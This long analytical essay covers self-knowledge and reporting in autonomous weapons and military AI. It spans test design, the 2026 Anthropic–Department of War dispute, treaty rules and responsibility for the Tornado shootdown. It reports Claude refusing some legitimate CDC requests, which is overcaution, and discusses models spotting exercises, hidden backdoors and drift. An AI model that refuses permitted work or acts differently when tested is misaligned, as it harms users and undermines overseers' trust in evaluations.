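Military exercises contain many clues that they are not real, such as invented place names and orders that arrive on schedule. Testers can remove some of these clues by replaying records of real operations. They can also run a model beside human staff during an operation and compare its recommendations with the staff's, without acting on the model's. A model might also mistake a real attack for an exercise and treat the targets as imaginary, so testers should look for this error as well as the reverse.

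### Documented military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had an interest in showing that the company supported the armed forces, but the courts that later heard its case against the Department also described extensive use. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, the armed forces used Claude mainly through the Maven Smart System, the software that brought information to senior commanders in the war against Iran.

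In these uses a person receives the model's output before anyone attacks. Neither side in the dispute claimed that Claude had directed a fully autonomous weapon. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reports that Pentagon officials said their rules already excluded using language models to direct such weapons and kept people in the loop for lethal decisions. The dispute was therefore about what a contract should allow in future.

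The present uses can still cause harm. If a model summarises twelve intelligence reports and leaves out the one that mentions a school, the officer who approves the strike is in the same position as the operator whose munition wrongly reports a clear picture.

### Two fears about reliability

In late 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations that followed, drawing partly on the two sides' emails.

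Anthropic argued that Claude might make mistakes. Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said they needed guardrails that didn't yet exist. He said the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability. In his statement, he gave no error rate and didn't specify what rate would be good enough. In an email, he attributed the restrictions to Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

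The Department of War worried that Claude might not do what it was told. According to Anthropic's undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would have no veto over the Department. After the talks failed, he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that allows the Department to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

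Under Secretary Emil Michael made the technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, that the model might "drift" and degrade as the company introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The California court found very little in the record to support these claims. Undisputed evidence showed that deployed versions of Claude don't change, that Anthropic can't access them or shut them down, and that it can replace a model only by training a new one, which the Department and cloud companies test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

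The court also asked why those tests would fail to identify drift or hidden biases, and the record contained no answer. Evaluation awareness is one possible answer, since testers judge a new model by its responses to prompts that imitate real work. But that would be a reason to distrust tests of every supplier's language model, including those that replaced Claude.

The fear of refusal has a somewhat better basis, because a model can learn in training to decline certain requests. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of the one for national security. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic's contractual restrictions on the Department, however, could not have stopped Claude in the middle of an operation, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

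Anthropic feared that a model would act when it should have stopped, and the Department feared that it would stop when it should have acted. Making a model more cautious usually reduces the first error and increases the second. Both sides could have learned something from a test of Claude's self-reports that put it in simulated missions, some within its abilities and some beyond them, and counted wrong actions and wrong refusals. The test wouldn't have ended the dispute, because they also disagreed about who should decide. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Department insisted that it, not a private company, must judge which functions are safe for its AI tools.

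### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic. It held that the Department had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. It also held that the statute behind this designation covers sabotage by adversaries, and that the evidence didn't support a finding of such sabotage.

Hegseth had also designated the company under a second statute, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two to one. The majority took the fear of refusal seriously, and Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only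 whether the Department's concern was reasonable, and held that the statute doesn't require malice. The dissenting judge thought that the statute does require malice.

The majority relied partly on the refusals at the disease-control agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority also considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The refusals are evidence that a language model can decline legitimate work, but they are weak evidence about the national-security version. Nor can a refusal rate be calculated from a few incidents without a count of all requests.

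The Department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided two days later, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the court would probably grant it, based on three earlier cases. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to direct a weapon.

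## What do law and policy require a weapon to know or report about itself?

Rules that make a weapon's behaviour depend on its own state are more than a century old. The earliest concern sea mines, which explode without any decision by an operator and can drift far from where a navy laid them. Later treaties and military policies add limits on time, area and faults. A weapon can't keep to many of these limits without some knowledge of itself, though the treaties and policies rarely mention self-awareness.

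### Mines that disarm themselves

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose, drifted into shipping lanes and kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the war. Governments responded in 1907 with the eighth Hague Convention, on mines that explode when a ship touches them. It requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

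Simple mechanisms can enforce these limits. The pull of a mooring cable can hold a switch closed, and if the cable snaps, a spring disconnects the detonator. A torpedo can't easily detect a miss, but one still running at the end of its range has missed, and a valve can let in water to sink it. Both mechanisms depend only on the weapon's own state. The one-hour limit needs a clock, and it resembles the ten-minute limit a commander might set on attacks by the tank munition without a link.

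Governments now discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Amended Protocol II, from 1996, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together may leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and monitored areas.

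If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, but only 10 after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in 1 per cent of the mines that the first leaves live, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Testers can check these figures. Testing about 3,000 mines without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 limit at 95 per cent confidence, by the same arithmetic as for missed warnings.

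The backup needs no self-knowledge. Under the Protocol's definition, a mine deactivates itself when an essential component, such as its battery, runs out for good. A stopped clock could prevent the mine from destroying itself, but the battery would still run down. Designers could give the tank munition the same kind of backup by using a warhead that needs electrical power to detonate. The munition would become harmless when the battery ran out at about 14:03, even if the software had frozen.

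Similar features determine which weapons the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans. It exempts a weapon that releases fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. The bomb in Work's example, with 40 small munitions, would release too many to qualify. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the treaty.

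### Time, area and other limits

No treaty sets such figures for autonomous weapons in general, so national policy matters more. The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Breaking Defense reports that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

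The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attacks in the time its commander and operator intended, or else stop or seek an operator's input. The 2023 version extends this to the area of the attack and to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", a small change that matters a good deal for what the weapon must know about itself. The table shows what the tank munition would need to know to comply with this and other clauses.

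| What the directive requires | What the munition would need to know | Kind of self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks in the intended time and area | Its position, the time, how long its attack will take, and the limits people set | State and authority |
| Keep to other constraints | Whether wind, light or ground exceed the conditions people approved | Competence, with environmental awareness |
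| Otherwise stop or obtain an operator's input | Whether its link works and whether it can still break off | Condition and state |
| Give transparent feedback on system status | Its faults, battery charge and current mode | Condition and state |
| Use technologies and data sources that staff can audit | What it did, and which data it used | History |

Suppose the munition's permission to strike expires at 14:00. If it finds a tank at 13:59 and needs 90 seconds to dive, it would strike 30 seconds late. To comply, it has to read the clock and predict how long its own attack will take. An operator with a good link can watch the clock and the map for it, but once jamming cuts the link, only the munition can check them.

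Under the directive, a munition that can't keep to its limits has to stop if it has no link, because it can't obtain an operator's input. This is stricter than the software that chose between firing, asking the operator and aborting by their scores, because that software fired once it could no longer ask. But the directive's rule applies only to limits that people have set, so it doesn't require a weapon to stop because its confidence in a target is low.

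The directive also leaves unclear what the munition must do when its camera loses a third of its picture. It counts any "degradation or loss of intended functionality" as a failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But it defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a damaged munition has to stop only if somebody has made a working camera one of its limits. The Department gives no figure for an acceptable level, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

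The requirement for feedback is just as open-ended. Like the Department's 2014 roadmap, it doesn't specify what a status report must contain or how soon it must arrive.

### Testing each state

The directive defines an "operating state" as a variable or set of variables that reflects a system's status. When a change after the first operational tests creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's test office can require further tests of how the weapon behaves in that state. This could cover degraded states, such as one in which the camera is damaged and satellite fixes are rejected.

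The number of such states grows quickly with the number of components. If each of five components can work, work badly or fail, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 72,900 trials. Testers therefore have to decide which combinations matter. They can reduce the work by grouping states according to how the weapon responds. If a munition stops attacking in 200 of the 243 states, its targeting needs thorough testing in only the other 43, though testers would still have to check that it recognises the 200 correctly.

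People are responsible for noticing some changes. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures. For example, if an enemy begins hanging nets over its tanks, intelligence staff may notice weeks before anyone can retrain the weapon.

This check is part of a review in which three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against objects such as missiles are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review when a military need is urgent. The tank munition would need approval because it searches for targets to attack instead of defending a ship or base.

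The Department's 2012 directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 version omits this rule. A weapon that began choosing its own targets after losing communications would now have an autonomous mode, which would normally need senior approval, so officials may allow what the 2012 rule prohibited.

### The update ordered in 2026

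The 2023 version of the directive was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but it remains unclear whether the Department issued it.

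In the memorandum, the President asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. To do this, a weapon needs at least an up-to-date copy of its authority to attack. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* adds that AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that contracts must ensure no company or adversary can disable or degrade it.

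This clause probably doesn't rule out a monitor that blocks attacks when the camera is damaged, provided that the armed forces control the monitor's settings and the supplier can't change them remotely. The clause concerns who can switch a system off, and such a monitor enforces a limit that the user has accepted.

A U.S. Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let it decide more of the content. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate draft's path through the full Congress as uncertain.

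A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Department how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. A rule on where a munition may operate would not protect against the false satellite signal described earlier, because the munition's check of its position would still pass.

Others want to change the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the current ones because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS would extend the definition to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if another machine delivers the weapon. Such a system would have a much larger "self" to monitor, including whether a radar feed had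 stopped or a list of protected hospitals was out of date.

### Systems that people can stop

The Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the directive applies them to weapons. Under the "governable" principle, the Department will design AI with "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

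The wording doesn't specify whether an operator or software has to notice the unintended behaviour. An advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, had proposed "human or automated" disengagement in 2019, but the Department dropped those words. If an operator has to notice, the weapon only needs to send accurate status data and stop on command. If software has to notice, the weapon needs a stored description of the intended behaviour to compare with its actual behaviour. As with a run-time monitor, this comparison is far easier for a flight path than for a choice of target.

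NATO adopted almost the same wording in 2021, under the heading "governability". In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding and which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. It also calls for safeguards that detect unintended consequences and allow people to deactivate a system. It says states should make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in software that keeps learning, by monitoring or other means. This requires knowledge of competence and a history of each version.

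Britain's Ministry of Defence published principles for military AI in 2022 and a directive for its staff in 2024. Systems must be demonstrably reliable, and the ministry must keep reviewing their performance as they learn or move to new settings. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Limits set beforehand depend more on the weapon's self-knowledge, because nobody is watching when it reaches one.

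There is little evidence on how closely projects follow such principles. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets, and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

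Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding, so the answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive. But an organisation that hasn't decided whether to monitor a system may not notice when the system's test results have gone out of date.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one government can block any proposal. Anews reports that a group of government experts spent years on autonomous weapons and, before the November 2026 Review Conference, agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

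The group's drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on the types of target, the duration and the area of an attack. To keep to such limits on its own, a weapon would need to know its position, the time and the terms of its authority. Limits on the type of target also depend on its competence, since a weapon restricted to tanks may attack other things if its software can't recognise a tank. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed measures that included self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation, terms also used in the law on mines.

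Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the Review Conference to start negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced organizers to cancel several formal meetings (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

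Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate has states "develop" an instrument over two years. That word was part of the compromise, because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Governments have not accepted any new duty yet. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference expects the work to clarify which weapons existing law allows states to prohibit and which they should regulate.

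The UN General Assembly offers another route because it votes by majority, though resolutions of this kind aren't binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and another a year later, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further draft resolution. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

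Not all of the 163 states favour a quick, binding treaty. The figure of around 100 from Geneva is a better guide to how many do. If the CCW fails, those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. It would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

### Ban, limit or leave to national rules

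The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects people can't predict. It would restrict all others, for instance by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

Self-knowledge could help a weapon avoid the ban on unpredictable weapons. A munition that reliably stops when it leaves its design envelope is easier to predict than one that carries on. But trials have to show that it stops reliably, and its effects would still depend on who is nearby. Self-knowledge makes no difference to the ban on targeting people, which would apply even to a weapon that recognised soldiers with perfect calibration and reported every fault.

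Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, likewise wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans can't meaningfully control. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the coalition in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. They fear that such weapons will become entrenched in military practice before any law exists. They also warn that some states have used the consensus rule to block progress.

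States that prefer national rules reply that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. On this view, each state should review and test its weapons and train its forces, and can adjust its policies as technology changes. The US directive partly supports this argument, because it is more detailed about testing and feedback than any draft treaty is likely to be. It also shows the weakness of national rules, since a president can order a new version in 90 days and a deputy secretary can waive the review.

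Binding rules could be useful without technical detail. The 1907 convention required mines that broke loose to become harmless, and left engineers to choose the mechanism. A comparable rule for autonomous weapons might require them to stop attacking when they can no longer establish their position, the time or the terms of their authority. Testers could check all three. A rule requiring a weapon to stop when it is "no longer competent" would be much harder to enforce, because states would first have to agree how to measure competence.

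### The judgement that stays with the commander

Three legal tests govern attacks. Distinction allows forces to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive.

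A weapon's self-knowledge helps most with precautions. If the tank munition reports that a third of its picture is missing, the commander knows it can't check its target properly and may have to call it back. A commander who ignored such a report would find it hard to claim he had done everything feasible.

But the same self-report can fit both a lawful attack and an unlawful one. Suppose a munition correctly reports, in each of two valleys, that 95 per cent of the objects it identifies as tanks are tanks. In the first valley, the other 5 per cent are abandoned tractors. In the second, they are buses carrying 30 civilians each, so the munition can be expected to hit 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 civilians per attack through mistaken identity alone.

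Distinction can also fail when the weapon identifies its target correctly. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that autonomous weapons may miss the "contextual signals" by which a person would recognise this. If a tank's crew has climbed out with raised hands, a munition could still correctly identify the tank with high confidence. The tank may remain a lawful target, but the crew beside it are not, and an attack has to take account of them.

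A weapon's onboard systems are even less able to assess military advantage. Destroying a tank that blocks the only bridge may matter a great deal at noon but hardly at all at 13:10, once friendly troops have crossed elsewhere. The munition can't measure this change. Even if someone transmitted the update, no formula determines how many civilian deaths taking the bridge would justify. The law leaves that to the judgement of a reasonable commander, and the Pentagon's law of war manual states that these duties fall on persons, not weapons.

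Defenders of greater delegation accept most of this, but deny that it requires a person to approve each strike. They say the commander makes the judgement before launch, by choosing an area and a time in which an attack would be lawful, and the weapon only carries it out, as a guided missile does. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, has argued that people could also set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each type of target in advance. The weapon would then estimate the harm from a strike and hold back if the estimate exceeded that limit.

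In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States also argued that machines can help protect civilians by making munitions harmless after use, improving estimates of an attack's effects and guiding weapons more accurately. A robot has less need to fire immediately in self-defence, so it can wait for better information. People under stress make grave mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they rejected a correct identification.

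These replies are strongest where conditions change little between the decision and the strike. When a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles over open sea, few civilians are nearby and the advantage of stopping a missile is obvious. The replies are weaker for the tank munition. A preset limit of no civilians within 50 metres works only if the munition can count them, and with a third of its picture missing, it might count none while a bus stands in the missing part. The munition could treat any missing picture as a breach of the limit, which would solve the camera problem. But it would still have no information that the bridge no longer mattered, so the commander would have to send an update or keep the flight short enough that the decision made at noon was still valid.

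## Who answers when a weapon was wrong about itself?

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

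The Patriot's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the object an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

The Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

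### An aircraft that didn't answer

Friendly aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which replies automatically to a coded radio request. Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted code (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The battery could send Mode 4 requests throughout, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes.

One reason may be that the battery had little contact with other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its usual links; people still made the decision to fire. The Ministry of Defence concluded that a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

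The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any requests during the mission. They concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. McCarthy, in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reasonably calls the fault "presumed", since investigators inferred it largely from the missing replies. The airmen had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure.

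The aircraft did not warn its crew about its own condition, and the battery treated its silence as a sign of an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005) explains that this was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 1,000 fails to answer and enemy missiles never answer. Among 4,000 friendly aircraft and one missile, five objects will be silent, and four of them will be friendly. The flight path check should have distinguished the aircraft from the missile, but the broad criteria weakened it.

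The Board added that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix it. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating, in which crews learned to trust the software. This way of operating is better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

### Who was held responsible

US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria and the aircraft's route. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

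The coroner, Andrew Walker, was harsher. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that he called the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticised the placing of the battery near a busy flight path and found its crew inadequately trained. The British inquiry had described the crew as fully trained, though in generic threats rather than in Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Walker gave a narrative verdict, which describes how someone died. A month earlier he had returned verdicts of unlawful killing on two soldiers who died the day after the airmen, according to an inquest table held by the UK Parliament.

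### Three kinds of law

Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which Britain has joined but the United States hasn't, a war crime normally requires a person to intend a result or to know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An honest mistake about the facts can remove that intent. Commanders are also responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but only if a person under their command committed a crime, because a munition can't commit one. National military law can also punish plain negligence.

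State responsibility doesn't require a guilty individual. A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they act against orders, if the conduct breaches an international obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as a breach. If it doesn't, the state may owe nothing when its weapon hits a bus that everyone had good reason to think was a tank. States sometimes pay without admitting liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

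Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness, but it is weak for American weapons. When victims' relatives sued the United States and the companies behind the Vincennes's combat system, a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the harm arose from combat (*Koohi v. United States*, 1992). In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition matters most here because a supplier that hides what it knows about a weapon's blind spots can lose this protection.

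### The weapon doesn't detect its fault

Mud covers part of the tank munition's lens. The self-test checks only the electronics, so the operator sees "camera healthy" and the munition hits a bus.

The operator could not have known, so a prosecutor would have no case against her. The commander is in much the same position, unless earlier flights had shown that mud causes errors. The designer is more likely to be held liable, because anyone who builds an outdoor camera can foresee mud, and a court might call the design defective. But if the Department approved a specification that required only an electronic self-test, the supplier would probably escape liability in the United States.

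The testers should have tried the weapon with a dirty lens. The Cove, an Australian Army website, includes checking the critical safety functions inside automated systems among its lessons from the Tornado. A tester who fails to do this may be fired, but the failure will rarely be a crime. If the attack broke the law, the state is responsible for it, but the state can argue that its forces took every feasible precaution.

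After the Tornado accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Correcting a fault is one way of answering for it, but it doesn't give the families a judgement about who should have corrected it earlier.

### The weapon detects its fault but doesn't report it

Now the software does detect the missing part of the picture, but it records this only in a maintenance file because the designers removed the alert after complaints about false alarms.

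The operator is as blameless as before, but the designers are more to blame because they decided what she would see. If they hid that decision from the buyer, they risk losing the protection for military suppliers and might face a charge of fraud. If officers asked for fewer alerts and approved the change, much of the responsibility moves to them. Testers also have less excuse than with the muddy lens, because they could have found the problem by comparing the file with the operator's screen.

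If the link was jammed, the munition may have tried to report and failed. An investigator would then look at the rule for what the munition does when it loses its link, and at the commander who accepted that rule for a mission where jamming was likely. The state's plea of reasonable mistake is also weaker, because its own equipment held the information that would have prevented the attack. It is unsettled whether data inside a munition counts as something the state knew.

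### The weapon reports its fault and people ignore it

If the operator reads "a third of the picture is missing" and approves the attack without getting another view of the target, she is the person most at risk of punishment, but a war crime may be hard to prove. If she thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the object was a bus, she knew of a risk, which is less than knowing that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. A charge of dereliction of duty under national military law is more realistic.

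Her commander may deserve more of the blame. An operator supervising twenty munitions can't study every alert, and someone assigned her that workload. If the commander knew that operators routinely dismissed alerts and he changed nothing, he chose the conditions in which she failed. Testers should have measured how operators respond to alerts under that workload.

The manufacturer can argue that its product worked, unless the warning was too vague for a reasonable operator to use. The case against the state is strongest here, because its own personnel had the information and the duty to take precautions.

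### The weapon reports wrongly and people believe it

The munition reports that 95 per cent of the objects it labels as tanks are tanks, the operator believes this, and the munition hits a tractor.

Her mistake was honest, so criminal law will usually excuse her. That changes if another aircraft was showing her a tractor at the time. Automation bias might explain why she ignored that picture, but it doesn't automatically excuse her.

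The next task is to find out where the 95 per cent came from. If the supplier claimed it for untested conditions, it misled the buyer. If testers measured it on a range crowded with tanks and recorded that, the fault lies with the staff who applied it to farmland, because only people can give the munition an estimate of how common tanks are there. If an enemy corrupted the report, the enemy shares responsibility for the result, but commanders still have to prepare for tricks they can foresee.

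The Patriot crew also believed a wrong report, although it was about the Tornado rather than the battery itself. The Ministry of Defence found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It makes little sense to blame a soldier for following such training, and more sense to blame the people who wrote it. But they wrote it long before the accident, for an institution that had reasons to prefer speed.

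### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that sometimes no one is responsible for what a learning machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer hands control of a machine to its operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

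A learning machine breaks this arrangement because it changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the building's owner didn't cause it. Neural networks add to the problem because nobody can read off what they have learned or what is missing. Systems that learn by trial and error must make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

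In a footnote he concedes that a manufacturer may still be responsible for selling a learning lift without adequate warning of its dangers. This is a large concession for weapons, because buyers can demand such warnings. Buyers can also forbid a weapon from learning after the tests, which removes the part of the problem caused by a machine that changes in use, although the network would still be hard to inspect.

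Matthias's principle also shows why a weapon's self-knowledge matters. If a munition reliably reports when it has left its design envelope, the operator knows when the manual no longer applies. She regains some control, and with it some responsibility. She loses both without noticing if the report is false.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that the gap makes it unethical to deploy autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He asks who should answer if such a weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, and rejects each candidate. The designers can't predict every choice of a machine built to make its own. The commander doesn't control those choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment"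 objection.

His argument is strongest for a machine that forms its own reasons, which present weapons don't. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues against the idea of a machine halfway between tool and person. It holds that a weapon should be responsible for its decisions if it really makes them, and that otherwise the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. This reply shows whose choices to examine, but it's possible that none of those people is at fault, because a hundred people can each make a small, reasonable choice and together cause a terrible result.

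The Tornado case is also a problem for Sparrow's argument. A human crew fired the missile, nobody was charged, and official investigations attributed the loss to eight factors. If a war is unjust whenever nobody can fairly be punished for a death, many accidents with ordinary weapons would make a war unjust. Sparrow might reply that the crew could have been blamed if they had been negligent. The question would then be whether a weapon rules out blame, and the four situations suggest that it seldom does so completely.

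### Blame for the nearest person

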